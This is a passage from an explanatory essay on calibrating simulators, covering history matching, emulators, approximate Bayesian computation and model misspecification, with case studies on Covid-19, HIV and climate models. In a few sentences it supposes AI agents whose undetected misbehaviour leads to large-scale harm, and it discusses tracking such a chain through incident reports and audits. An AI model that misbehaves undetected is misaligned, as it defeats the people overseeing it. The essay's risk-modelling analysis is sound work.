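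History matching uses the same decomposition for a more modest purpose. It looks for settings that could not plausibly have produced the observation, even after allowing for every known source of error, and discards them. The test is a number called the implausibility:

I = |observation − emulator prediction| / √(V_emulator + V_discrepancy + V_observation)

Each V is a variance, the square of a standard deviation. The usual cutoff is 3, based on Friedrich Pukelsheim's theorem that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. An acceptable setting should therefore rarely score above 3.

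Suppose the hospital had 120 admissions on the worst day and the emulator predicts 150 at some setting. The standard deviations are 5 for the emulator, 12 for the discrepancy and 6 for the observation. The variances add up to 25 + 144 + 36 = 205, whose square root is 14.3. The gap between prediction and observation is 30, so the implausibility is 30 / 14.3 = 2.1, and the setting is not ruled out.

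If the analyst leaves out the discrepancy, the variances add up to only 61, the square root is 7.8 and the implausibility rises to 3.8. She would wrongly discard the setting, since the simulator's known flaws are large enough to explain the gap. She would have kept it with any discrepancy whose standard deviation was above 6.2, so the decision depends on how inaccurate she believes her simulator to be.

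A setting can also survive because nobody knows much about it. If the emulator predicts 200 admissions with a standard deviation of 30, the implausibility is only 2.4. Suppose new runs nearby confirm the prediction and bring the standard deviation down to 5. The implausibility becomes 5.6, and the setting goes. For this reason, history matching proceeds in waves:

1. Spread a batch of runs over all the settings still under consideration.
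2. Fit emulators to the outputs.
3. Calculate the implausibility at a very large number of settings and discard those above the cutoff.
4. Return to step 1 with the remaining settings. Stop when the emulator's uncertainty is small compared with the discrepancy and measurement error, or when no settings remain.

The emulators improve with each wave because the runs are packed into a smaller region, where the output usually varies more smoothly.

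Bower, Vernon and colleagues (2010), in *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation*, applied this to a simulator with 16 uncertain parameters. Trying just five values of each would have needed more than 100 billion runs and 100 million years of processor time. They compared the simulator with counts of real galaxies at 11 levels of brightness, and four waves eliminated nearly everything:

| Wave | New runs | Share of the original space remaining |
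|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 1,400 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1,600 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.26% |

In the first three waves, they ignored each setting's worst score among the individual brightness levels so that one faulty emulator could not rule out a good setting. They then ran the simulator 2,000 more times inside the final region and applied a stricter cutoff of 2.5, which 113 runs passed. Many parameters still had wide ranges because a change in one could make up for a change in another. The group's own best-fitting model from 2006 was an atypical one among many acceptable choices.

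Bower and colleagues used expert judgement to set the size of the discrepancy. They made altered versions of the real galaxy counts and asked an expert which ones were bad enough to justify rejecting a simulation that produced them. From the answers they chose a tolerance band spanning a factor of two in the number of galaxies. By the fourth wave this allowance was the largest source of uncertainty, and measurement error hardly mattered. The 0.26% therefore reflects an expert's tolerance as well as the astronomical data. They acknowledge that the judgement is subjective and say they deliberately made it generous, since one can always tighten it later and see what else is ruled out.

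### Survival without probabilities

Practitioners call the remaining settings "non-implausible" or "not yet ruled out". *Using history matching for prior choice* (2016) explains that "plausible" would claim too much, because we know only that these settings have not failed so far.

The company with 16 incident reports shows how this differs from a posterior. Its simulator's output is random, so the variance between runs is added to the other variances under the square root. We assume no other error for simplicity. The combinations of incident rate and reporting probability that average 4 reports a year have a standard deviation of 2, so their implausibility is (16 − 4) / 2 = 6. The combination that averages 64 also scores 6, and the one that averages 1 scores 15. The two that average 16 score zero, so history matching keeps them. ABC kept the same two and gave each a probability of one half,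 but history matching gives them no probabilities because it doesn't use a prior.

This restraint is sensible for a crude simulator. In *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation*, Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2015) argue that complex models are often too inaccurate to justify detailed probabilities for their parameters. To compute a full posterior, the analyst must specify the shape of every error distribution, and Vernon and colleagues caution that some of the extra detail may come from those choices. History matching needs only means and variances. It can also discard a setting that fails on one output before the analyst has emulated the others.

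History matching cannot give probabilities, such as the probability that the company has more than 100 incidents a year. It can only show that both 40 and 160 remain possible. The share of the parameter space that survives can't be used as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen at the start. If Bower and colleagues had doubled the initial range of one parameter and found no new matches in the added part, their 0.26% would have become 0.13% with no change in the evidence.

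Researchers who need probabilities can calculate them after history matching, within the region that remains. O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025) did this with an epidemic simulator in *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*. They used history matching to remove more than 99% of the parameter space, then ran ABC on the rest. They assumed no discrepancy between the simulator and reality because many earlier runs had matched the data, and they note that this assumption removes more settings. As the hospital example shows, it can remove good ones, and ABC cannot recover them if its prior no longer covers them.

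### When nothing survives

Sometimes history matching discards every setting. Andrianakis and colleagues list three possible reasons: the simulator rests on wrong assumptions, the analyst has misjudged the errors, or the code has a bug. They consider it an advantage that the method can return an empty set, because other calibration methods will try to produce a posterior however badly the simulator fits. For example, an ABC analysis that keeps the closest 1% of its runs will keep some even if all of them are far from the data.

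If no setting survives, the analyst can also calculate how large the discrepancy would have to be for one to survive. Suppose that every setting of the outbreak simulator produces at least 200 admissions, while the hospital had 120. With the same emulator and measurement errors as before, the discrepancy would need a standard deviation of about 25 for the best setting to survive, more than twice the 12 that she had allowed. If she believes her simulator is that inaccurate, her forecasts should carry the same margin of error. If she does not, something is missing from the simulator, and Andrianakis and colleagues recommend developing it further.

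A faulty emulator can cause a false alarm by discarding settings at which the simulator would have matched the observations. Iskauskas and colleagues consider this the more serious kind of emulator error, because a later wave can remove a bad setting that was wrongly kept but will not reconsider a good one that was discarded. Their software checks for this error by comparing the emulator's classifications with real simulator runs. Finding many surviving settings is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some will always survive if the analyst allows a large enough discrepancy.

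### A copy needs an original

Emulators of this kind learn only from pairs of inputs and outputs. As Collins and colleagues explain, they treat the simulator as a black box, so they work even when nobody can inspect its code. For the same reason, they contain no information about the world beyond what the simulator and the analyst's assumptions supply. The same applies to neural surrogates. *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) uses one to generate extra training examples for neural posterior estimation, which cut the number of real simulations by 90% in tests on a model of asset prices. The extra examples follow the surrogate's distribution, so their value depends on how closely it matches the simulator, and they don't make the asset-price model a more accurate description of real markets.

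An emulator could therefore help with an AI threat model that has a working but slow simulator, such as one in which AI agents spend days on tasks in an artificial company. It cannot help with the step from undetected misbehaviour to large-scale harm, because there are no simulator runs to fit it to. Adding a discrepancy term would not solve this. In the galaxy study, an expert could look at real galaxy counts and judge how far a simulation might stray from them, but there are no real cases of large-scale AI harm for an expert to look at.

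## Where have these methods worked in epidemiology and climate science?

Epidemiologists and climate scientists do have real cases to compare with their simulators, and they have used history matching, emulators and ABC on models that governments consulted. In most of the studies below, the methods found settings that reproduce the data, sometimes with a small fraction of the runs earlier searches needed. Few of the studies also tested the model out of sample, on data not used to build or tune it, and the results of such tests were mixed.

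### Covid-19 in Seattle

Covasim is an agent-based model, which means it simulates individual people as they meet and infect each other. More than a dozen countries have used it. Its developers first fitted it to King County, which includes Seattle, by searching for single runs that resembled the county's records. According to O'Gara and colleagues, this took more than 100,000 runs and nearly 35 days of computing time. But each run depends on a random seed, the number that fixes all its chance events, so a setting that matched the records with one seed could miss them with another.

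O'Gara and colleagues looked for settings that match the data on average across random seeds. They varied four unknowns: the chance of transmission per contact, how much restrictions affected transmission at work and in the community, how much they affected it in care homes, and how much more likely people with symptoms were to get tested. Trying every combination of 40 values for each would take 2.56 million runs, or nearly two and a half years of computing at about 30 seconds a run.

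Instead, they ran 50 settings in each wave, repeating each one 20 or 25 times with different seeds. They fitted emulators to the results and compared the emulators' predictions with the county's diagnoses, deaths and estimated active infections on several dates between March and June 2020. They made the implausibility cutoff stricter as the emulators improved.

| Wave | Implausibility cutoff | Share of settings remaining |
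|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.23% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.58% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.14% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.82% |

They then built emulators of daily diagnoses and deaths inside the surviving region and ran ABC on the emulators to get 10,000 draws from an approximate posterior. The whole analysis used 5,300 runs of Covasim, about a twentieth of the original number.

To check the result, O'Gara and colleagues took 50 settings from the posterior and ran the real simulator with new seeds. The runs reproduced the county's diagnoses and deaths well, though active infections were harder to match. Although they call this out-of-sample matching, they compared the runs with the same spring records they had used for the fitting. The check therefore shows that the fit doesn't depend on a lucky choice of seeds, but it doesn't test whether the model could predict the summer.

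There is a hint that it might have struggled. When they projected the model beyond June, assuming expanded testing and contact tracing, projected infections spiked after the stay-at-home order ended and diagnoses then fell quickly. They reported that the runs from the original calibration, which took much more computation, seemed to follow the data more closely.

The fit also left a trade-off like the one in the incident reports. A higher transmission rate could match the records as well as a lower one if the effect of restrictions at work and in the community changed to compensate. The model has no separate parameter for under-reporting. O'Gara and colleagues assume that the testing parameter will absorb it, which is reasonable for predicting diagnoses but makes the fitted value hard to interpret as evidence about who got tested.

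### HIV in 25 villages

Andrianakis and colleagues tackled a harder problem of the same kind in Uganda. Their simulator models individuals' sexual partnerships and HIV infections, and has 22 unknowns, 20 of which describe sexual behaviour. The data come from a population in south-west Uganda that researchers have followed since 1989, testing residents of 25 villages for HIV every year. Andrianakis and colleagues chose 18 targets from these records: the numbers of men and of women in 2008, HIV prevalence in each sex in 1992, 2001 and 2007, and ten measures of how many partners people had.

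One simulation took between ten minutes and three hours, and Andrianakis and colleagues ran each setting 100 times to average out chance. Screening the first wave's candidates with the simulator itself would have taken about a thousand years. It took less than five minutes with emulators on a cluster of 240 machines. Two of the targets, HIV prevalence among men and women in 2007, were at first too erratic for an emulator to predict. The researchers left them out of the first wave and added them later, once the search had moved to a region where the simulator's output was less erratic.

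After nine waves, the surviving region was about one part in 100 billion of the original space. Of 500 more settings run from inside it, 65% matched all 18 targets. In *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2016), the same team also emulated how much the output varies between repeated runs. This cut the number of simulator runs by 43% and the total time by 30% compared with the earlier version.

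This is very impressive as a search but weaker as evidence about HIV in Uganda, because a simulator with 22 adjustable numbers has a good chance of matching 18 targets even if parts of it are wrong. Nine of the 22 unknowns had flat posteriors, so the data provided almost no information about them. All the targets date from 2008 or earlier and were used in the fit, so there were no later prevalence figures to test predictions against. Andrianakis and colleagues warn that an input that matches past data well will not necessarily predict future data well.

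They make a good case that the flat posteriors are useful for deciding which new data to collect. They also did more calibration than most of the field. In a review they cite of 115 models of HIV transmission among men who have sex with men, only 18% had any formal calibration.

### JUNE in England

JUNE, the slow simulator from the previous section, has 20 unknowns. Thirteen set how intense contact is in places such as schools, pubs, companies and care homes. The rest concern things such as social distancing and the initial number of infections. The builders took most of the other details from outside sources. They used a census for the households, and surveys of social contact for how many people of each age someone typically meets at home, at school and at work.

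Vernon and colleagues used data on deaths, both in hospital and in total, from 19 March to the end of August 2020. They rejected confirmed cases because the count depended heavily on how many tests were available, which kept changing, and hospital admissions because hospitals recorded them with varying care during the peak. The first two waves of history matching used only national deaths up to May, to rule out the most implausible settings. The next three added the later months and England's seven regions.

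By the fifth wave of runs, JUNE matched the first epidemic wave reasonably well. It also matched several regions at once, although it has no parameters for individual regions. Differences in who lives where and how people mix may therefore explain much of why the epidemic took a different course in London, though Vernon and colleagues say that this needs more investigation. The regional deaths were among the targets, so the regional match isn't an independent test. Eight of the 20 unknowns remained relatively unconstrained, and more contact at work could be offset by less contact at home.

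Vernon and colleagues then extended the simulation to December 2020. They let five more parameters vary, including the infectiousness of a new variant, and adjusted them to the new data, so this was not a forecast. Even with the extra parameters, the simulated second wave started a little late and partly overshot in November and December. They present the exercise as a quick look at whether JUNE could fit the next period at all, and leave prediction to later work.

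### The same model in Germany

In *JUNE-Germany*, Akdogan, Heger and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulator with German data and fitted it to deaths in Rhineland-Palatinate, a state of 3.6 million people, between 1 October and 14 December 2020. They then made the prediction by keeping the parameters fixed and running the model on to late February 2021.

It got the timing right. The simulated second wave peaked when the real one did and lasted about as long, although hospital admissions fell somewhat too early. The totals for the whole wave were less consistent:

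| | Simulated | Recorded | Simulated as a share of recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 5,181 | 5,638 | 92% |
| Deaths | 1,550 | 3,195 | 49% |

This pattern is strange because Akdogan and colleagues had fitted the model to deaths, not to hospital patients. They suggest that the German data may be poor, and they doubt that more rounds of fitting would have helped much. Even during the fitting period, the best setting gave too few deaths among people over 60 and too many among those aged 35 to 59.

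The simulator's error can't be only in how fast the virus spread. If we scaled up the simulated epidemic until it produced the recorded 3,195 deaths, and everything else grew in proportion, it would also produce about 10,700 hospital patients, nearly twice the real number. The simulator has about 30 deaths for every 100 hospital patients and the records have 57, which suggests a problem in the part of the model that determines how ill people get and where they die, or in the way the state counted deaths. The close match on hospital patients may then be partly luck.

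Infections are even harder to judge. The simulation matched the recorded cases among people over 60, but it produced about three times as many infections among younger adults as the state had recorded, and the gap was larger for children aged 5 to 14. Akdogan and colleagues attribute the difference to unreported infections. This is plausible because young people often had mild symptoms, but a simulator that overestimated how easily young people catch the virus would produce the same gap. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) had the same difficulty with a different model in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*. Several sets of assumptions all gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions, but very different numbers of people who had been infected or were immune.

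### Thirty-six districts and an experiment nobody ran

In *Why a Mayor cannot Change the Course of a Pandemic*, the German group (Heger, Akdogan and Schott, 2023) also tested whether the model could reproduce differences in infection rates between the state's 36 districts and cities, differences that had not been used to fit it. Because they first multiplied all the simulated infections by a single factor to match the overall level in the records, only the differences between districts test the model.

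The JUNE-Germany simulator reproduced the variation in infections between districts. The standard deviation was 54 ± 6 per 10,000 inhabitants for recorded infections and 57 ± 7 for simulated ones. Because the simulator matched this variation without including local information campaigns or testing drives, Heger and colleagues conclude that local measures can have had only a limited effect.

The first half of this is a success for the model. The conclusion about mayors is less secure because both figures have wide margins of error. If the true spread was 60 and the simulator's was 50, each about one margin away from the reported value, local influences could have a standard deviation of about 33 infections per 10,000. (Independent sources of variation add as squares, and 60² − 50² is about 33².) That is an eighth of the average infection rate, and a mayor might well consider a reduction of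 that size worthwhile.

A third study, *On the Impact of School Closures on COVID-19 Transmission in Germany* (Heger, Akdogan and Schott, 2023), used the same fitted model to estimate how infections would have changed if schools had stayed open, which no data could check directly. It simulated the second wave twice with each of 30 settings that matched the records, once with schools closed, as they were, and once with schools open. Infections were 2.5 times as high on average with schools open, and between 2.4 and 2.7 times as high for every setting.

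They argue that a ratio like this is more trustworthy than either of its numbers, because most of the simulator's errors affect both runs alike and cancel out. Under-reporting does cancel out, because if the state recorded one infection in three, it would do so whether schools were open or closed. An error in how much children infect each other at school would not, since it affects one run far more than the other. Children are also the age group for which simulated and recorded infections differed most. The range from 2.4 to 2.7 is narrow, but it comes from 30 versions of one simulator, all of which would share such an error.

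### Why wide inputs are no substitute for a test

The predictions of CovidSim, the Imperial College London model that helped turn British policy towards suppressing the virus in March 2020, depend heavily on inputs that nobody knows exactly. The model has 940 inputs. If we vary only the 19 that matter most, over ranges taken from data and expert opinion, and run the model 3,000 times for each policy, the standard deviation of the predicted death toll is 61% of its mean under a strict policy and 39% under a looser one. The standard deviations of the inputs average about 20% of their means, so the model amplifies the uncertainty two- to threefold.

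The average prediction under the strict policy is also almost double the original one, and there is a small chance of a toll five or six times as high. Nobody could have known this from the single original figure. Just three inputs account for half to two thirds of the variation: the time between infection and becoming infectious, the delay before sick people isolate, and the effect of social distancing on contacts.

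The United Kingdom's recorded deaths mostly fell outside even these wide ranges, rising earlier and faster than the model allows under either policy. The simulated epidemic starts too late, and the government did not follow the assumed rules for switching restrictions on and off. The Imperial team had not claimed that its figures would match the coming months. All these runs go forwards, without fitting the inputs to data. Fitting would have narrowed the ranges and might have moved them closer to the records, but only if the start date and the policy rules had also been adjustable.

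### A million versions of the climate

Climate scientists have taken this approach furthest. Their most detailed simulators, called Earth system models, divide the atmosphere and oceans into a three-dimensional grid and take a long time to run. For many questions, researchers instead use simple climate models, which predict little more than the planet's average temperature but can simulate tens to thousands of years per second. Climate scientists also call these simple models emulators, although most use physical equations rather than the statistical fitting described in the last section.

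One of the best known is FaIR (Finite-amplitude Impulse Response). In Smith, Cummins and colleagues (2024), in *fair-calibrate v1.4.1*, its developers describe how they fit it. Its temperature equations are a more detailed version of an energy budget:

N = F − κT

F is the forcing, which is the extra heating from greenhouse gases minus the cooling from aerosols (tiny airborne particles that reflect sunlight). T is the warming so far. The planet loses κ more heat to space for each degree of warming. N is the heat still building up, mostly in the oceans. Once N falls to zero, warming stops at F / κ.

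Past warming alone cannot settle κ. Suppose that the planet has warmed by 1.2°C and is still gaining 0.8 watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases supply 3.5 watts, and that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add 4 watts. Nobody knows exactly how much the aerosols cool. Two possible values give:

| Aerosol cooling (watts) | Forcing F | κ = (F − 0.8) / 1.2 | Eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles (4 / κ) |
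|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.83 | 2.2°C |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 4.0°C |

Both versions have warmed by 1.2°C so far, but one is nearly twice as sensitive to carbon dioxide as the other. This is the same problem as with incident reports, with aerosols in place of the reporting rate. Climate scientists can make progress on it because they have other evidence, such as measurements of ocean heat and separate studies of aerosols.

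The fitting has three stages:

1. Fit FaIR's temperature equations to 49 Earth system models, each of which simulated 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The differences between these models help to determine the prior.
2. Draw a very large number of parameter sets from the prior and run FaIR through history with each.
3. Keep a small group of sets that agrees with the observations and with ranges that experts have assessed from many lines of evidence.

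Two versions of the result are public. *FaIR v1.6.2 calibrated and constrained parameter set* (2021) is the group used for the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. *fair calibration data* contains the newer version 1.6.0 of the calibration, which includes temperatures up to 2024.

| | Sets drawn | Sets kept | Share kept | Must match assessed future warming? |
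|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth Assessment | 1,000,000 | 2,237 | 0.22% | Yes |
| Version 1.6.0 | 1,600,000 | 841 | 0.05% | No |

The newer version begins like rejection ABC, by discarding every parameter set whose simulated temperatures typically differ from the record by 0.19°C or more. It then selects a group of the remaining sets in which eight quantities, such as recent warming and aerosol forcing, have the distributions that observations or expert assessments give them. The developers chose to keep 841 sets, so the share kept doesn't measure how much the data ruled out. They also caution that the newest calibration isn't always the best one for a given purpose.

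The IPCC needed simple climate models because one part of its Sixth Assessment covered more than 1,800 scenarios for future emissions, too many to run through Earth system models. Smith and colleagues report that the IPCC tested four simple models and judged three of them, including FaIR, good enough. As with ABC, the probability of staying below 2°C in a scenario is the share of the 2,237 versions of FaIR in which warming stays below that level.

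Of these examples, this one is closest to what people hope such methods can do for AI, because it assigns probabilities to futures that nobody has observed. But those probabilities come only partly from observations. The ensemble for the Sixth Assessment also had to match the report's own ranges for climate sensitivity and for future warming in a handful of standard scenarios, so its agreement with the IPCC on those scenarios is not evidence that its projections are right. The ensemble added a consistent way to extend the experts' judgement to all the other scenarios, using physics where that judgement gave no ranges. Version 1.6.0 drops the condition on future warming, so its probabilities depend more on physics and observations.

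Calibrations that fit the past well can also disagree about the future. Smith and colleagues calibrated FaIR twice, once with the emission records used in the Sixth Assessment and once with updated ones. Both calibrations met similar climate constraints but gave very different projections for the same future scenario. If revising historical emissions can change projections this much in a field with such good records, the ensemble's stated range is probably too narrow to cover everything that could be wrong.

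### How old climate projections turned out

The IPCC published the Sixth Assessment between 2021 and 2023, so nobody can yet check its FaIR ensemble's projections for the later part of the century, but older projections can be checked. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. Some of the others used the wrong amount of forcing, because modellers could not know how much carbon dioxide and other gases people would emit. When Hausfather and colleagues accounted for this, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

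The accuracy of these projections is evidence that the physics they share with FaIR can predict decades ahead, but it does not test ABC or history matching, which they did not use. The record also suggests why climate projections have held up better than many epidemic forecasts. A climate modeller can predict what will happen if emissions follow a certain path without predicting the path itself, and the forecast does not affect how the atmosphere responds. In an epidemic, people change their behaviour within weeks of hearing the news, and the policy that CovidSim holds fixed when predicting deaths may soon be replaced.

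### What the successes share

In all these cases, researchers knew a good deal about the mechanism before they fitted anything. FaIR gets its energy budget from physics, and JUNE gets its households and workplaces from a census, so researchers had to estimate at most a few dozen parameters from the data. I think this condition matters most when predicting a situation that has never occurred, because a flexible curve could match the temperature record since 1850 as closely as FaIR does and still predict almost any future temperature.

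For the same reason, it matters that the later, warmer projections depend on the same energy budget as the ones Hausfather and colleagues could check.

The data also recorded the same process repeatedly. Thermometer records cover more than 150 years of warming, the Ugandan villages had an HIV test every year, and Covid-19 deaths were reported daily. With so many observations, researchers in some of these studies could discard more than 99% of the parameter settings. They still could not separate parameters that compensate for each other, and had to look for a different kind of evidence, as with aerosols.

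Predictions were most reliable for quantities close to the ones in the data. Covasim matched diagnoses and deaths better than active infections, and the models that Koenen and colleagues ran agreed on deaths but not on immunity. Closeness did not guarantee accuracy, however. JUNE-Germany predicted half the actual number of deaths, even though its developers had fitted it to earlier deaths. They discovered the error because the wave ended within three months of the fitting period and the state published its deaths. Without those later records, the model's accurate timing and good match on hospital patients would have made it look more reliable than it was.

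For the first steps of the AI chain, companies could compare each month's predictions with their incident counts and audits. The step to large-scale harm has no such records. It also lacks a mechanism that scientists have already established by other means, which FaIR relies on when it goes beyond its data.

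## What happens to the answer when the simulator is wrong?

Any simulator of the AI chain would rest partly on guesses about the mechanism, so it would almost certainly be wrong somewhere. The methods usually still return a posterior that looks like any other, and different methods can return very different posteriors from the same data.

Statisticians call a model misspecified if no parameter values make it match the process that produced the data. Nearly every model is misspecified in this sense. Kelly and colleagues use a narrower idea for methods that compare summaries. Write b(θ) for the average summaries the simulator produces at θ, b* for the average summaries of the real process, and d for the distance between them. The model is incompatible if

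min over θ of d(b*, b(θ)) > 0,

which means that no parameter value reproduces the expected summaries. A model can be wrong in many ways and still be compatible, provided that the summaries leave out whatever it gets wrong.

A larger company might receive an average of 16 incident reports a month. One faulty software release can set off a dozen reports at once, so they come in clusters, and the variance of the monthly count is 80. The analyst's simulator treats incidents as independent, so its counts follow a Poisson distribution. The variance of a Poisson distribution always equals its mean, so no rate can give both a mean of 16 and a variance of 80.

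### The best wrong answer

With plenty of data and a tolerance as small as the runs allow, ABC settles on the parameter value whose average summaries come closest to the real ones. Statisticians call this the pseudo-true parameter. If the analyst compares means and variances, a rate r produces the summaries (r, r), and the squared distance to the real ones is (r − 16)² + (r − 80)². This is smallest at r = 48. Her choice of summaries decides the answer:

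| Summaries compared | Monthly rate that ABC settles on |
|---|---|
| Mean | 16 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 16.6 |
| Mean and variance | 48 |

The standard deviation and the variance contain the same information, but the variance is a much larger number, so it dominates the distance. Dividing each summary by its typical spread would change the answer again.

Inference with the exact Poisson likelihood would converge to 16. In general, likelihood-based inference approaches the value that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the model's distribution approximates the real one. Chatha and colleagues call such an estimate wrong but interpretable. It can still be a poor guide, because the divergence is very sensitive to outliers.

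Even when the estimate is sensible, its stated uncertainty may be wrong. The real counts have five times the variance that the Poisson model assumes, so a 95% interval for the average rate would contain the true average only about 62% of the time. *Model Misspecification in ABC* (2017) shows a similar problem with rejection ABC, which converges to a pseudo-true value under fairly general conditions but produces intervals that do not have their stated coverage.

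The same paper finds that regression adjustment, a popular refinement of ABC, can give a very different answer from plain ABC. It fits a line relating parameters to summaries among the accepted runs, then shifts each accepted value along the line to correct for the remaining gap between simulated and real summaries. This helps when the gap is small, but when the model is incompatible, the gap never closes and the line extends into a region with no runs. In an example from *Robust Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020), the analyst assumes the wrong variance for normally distributed data. As the error grows, plain and adjusted ABC give very different posteriors for the mean.

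### One data set, four methods

Kelly and colleagues compare the main methods on a model that is badly wrong. Their data are 100 observations from a stochastic volatility process, in which the size of the fluctuations itself changes randomly over time. The model they fit is a moving average, in which each observation is a new random shock plus θ times the previous shock:

y_t = w_t + θ w_(t−1)

The shocks have a variance of 1, and θ lies between −1 and 1. The two summaries are the variance of the series and the covariance between neighbouring observations. The model's expected summaries are (1 + θ², θ), while those of the real process are about (0.0007, 0). Setting θ to zero matches the covariance, but the model's variance is always at least 1.

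Zero is a sensible answer, since neighbouring observations in the real process are uncorrelated. ABC finds it, because θ = 0 minimises the ordinary distance between the summaries. Synthetic likelihood produces several peaks, all away from zero. We can see why by measuring the same mismatch in two ways, using standard large-sample formulas for how much the summaries vary between runs:

| θ | Ordinary distance | Distance in standard deviations | Height of the bell curve, relative to θ = 0 |
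|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.02 | 6.3 | 51 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 6.3 | 46 |

Negative values of θ give the same figures. As θ moves away from zero, the simulated summaries get further from the real ones, but they also vary more between runs, so the larger gap amounts to fewer standard deviations. The synthetic likelihood is therefore highest near 0.9 and −0.9, although the gap is more than six standard deviations at every value of θ. A posterior contains only relative probabilities, so it doesn't show that every value fits badly.

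Neural likelihood estimation also went wrong, with a posterior pressed against the boundary of the allowed range. The summaries are roughly normal, so the likelihood it learned resembles the bell curve that synthetic likelihood assumes. Neural posterior estimation did well and stayed near zero, but this is not a reason to trust it in general. Kelly and colleagues say that it is hard to predict how either neural method will behave under misspecification, and that the theory for this case is much less developed for neural methods than for ABC.

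### How a network can be confident and wrong

A network for neural posterior estimation learns from simulated data only. Suppose each record covers 24 months of incident reports, and the network receives the mean and variance of the monthly counts. In the simulated records the two are always fairly close. Training makes the network's rate estimates more accurate on such records, but it doesn't constrain the output for a mean of 16 and a variance of 80, because practically no simulated record looks like that. Two networks with the same training loss could give very different estimates, such as a rate near 16 and a rate near 48. The width of the posterior is just as unconstrained, so either estimate could come with a narrow interval.

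*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) explains that incompatible summaries force the network to extrapolate in this way, often with overconfident or misleading results. Delaunoy studied a different problem, overconfidence that can occur even when the simulator is right.

Machine learning researchers normally detect poor generalisation by measuring the loss, or average penalty, on validation data held out from training. An image classifier is validated on real photographs, but in simulation-based inference the validation data are more runs of the same simulator, so the two networks above would get the same validation loss too. Kelly and colleagues point out in their 2025 review that a low loss shows only that the network works on data from the assumed simulator.

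According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), likelihood-based methods can work better when the model is wrong, as long as the model makes the real data improbable but not impossible. For example, an analyst who has a formula for the Poisson likelihood can calculate it for any record, however strange.

### What the remedies assume

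One approach is to choose summaries that the simulator can reproduce. In the moving-average example, dropping the variance leaves only the covariance, which θ = 0 matches exactly. If outliers are the problem, a median is safer than a mean. Some methods train a network to find summaries that are informative and similar in simulated and real data, and others rely on an expert to remove misleading ones.

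All of these assume that the discarded features are irrelevant to the question. If the analyst at the larger company compares only the mean, she gets the right average of 16. But she may also want to know how often the company will receive 40 or more reports in a month. At a rate of 16, her Poisson simulator predicts this in one month in 3 million. A negative binomial distribution with the right mean and variance, a common model for clustered counts, predicts it in about one month in 56. Comparing only the mean made her simulator compatible with the data, but it also discarded the evidence that the simulator's tail was wrong.

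Generalised Bayesian inference keeps the data but replaces the likelihood with a loss, a chosen measure of how badly each parameter value fits:

posterior ∝ exp(−w × loss) × prior

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood and the weight w is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. A smaller weight makes the data count for less, which widens the posterior. But Kelly and colleagues report that lowering the weight has generally been ineffective, and sometimes harmful, for likelihoods estimated from simulations. In the moving-average example, halving the weight would lower the advantage of θ = 0.9 over θ = 0 from 51 to about 7, but the peaks would stay in the wrong places.

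Changing the loss works better. A popular choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two samples by how similar their points are and limits the influence of any single extreme point. It performed best of three distances in a test where a fraction of the data was contaminated. The analyst still has to assume that her loss ignores the errors she doesn't care about and no others. If she is studying extreme months, for example, a measure designed to ignore a few of them would be a poor choice.

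A third approach adds adjustment parameters, one for each summary, that can absorb a mismatch:

real summaries = simulated summaries + Γ

The prior for each adjustment is concentrated near zero but has heavy tails, so the adjustments stay small unless a large one is needed to fit the data. They are similar to Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term, but applied to summaries. With these adjustments, synthetic likelihood moved back towards θ = 0 in the moving-average example. The adjustment for the variance also moved clearly away from its prior, which identified the variance as the summary that the model could not reproduce. Neural versions of this idea exist, including one that gives each summary a probability of being misspecified.

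Here the analyst assumes that most summaries are sound and that a simple shift or extra noise describes the error in the rest. If a wrong mechanism distorts all the summaries together, fitting may change the model's ordinary parameters to match part of the distortion and leave the shift and noise adjustments near zero.

Kelly, Frazier and colleagues combine adjustments with preconditioning, in which a rough ABC run discards simulations far from the data before the network is trained. Broad priors can produce many useless simulations. In one brain-cell simulator that Kelly and colleagues cite, 99.98% of runs from the prior had at least one undefined feature. Preconditioning improved accuracy and calibration in two synthetic examples and one real one. It depends on the closest simulations resembling the data in the respects that matter.

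#### Confidence sets for a model known to be false

In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) use no priors. A standard confidence set contains every parameter value that a statistical test fails to reject as the true one. If the model is wrong, there is no true value, so the set loses its guarantee. The paper instead targets the projection parameter, the value that brings the model's distribution closest to the real one, and builds a confidence set for it by comparing how well different values fit the data.

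The set then contains the best-fitting value at its stated rate, even when the model is wrong. But which value fits best depends on the chosen measure of distance, and the guarantee does not show that this value describes a real mechanism. The method also assumes that observations are independent, which is a problem for incident reports that arrive in clusters. A companion paper covers dependent data.

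#### Learning the error from real data

Several recent methods use real observations whose parameter values nobody knows, which are called unlabelled data. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes one that relies on a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

p(x) = p(x | θ) × p(θ) / p(θ | x)

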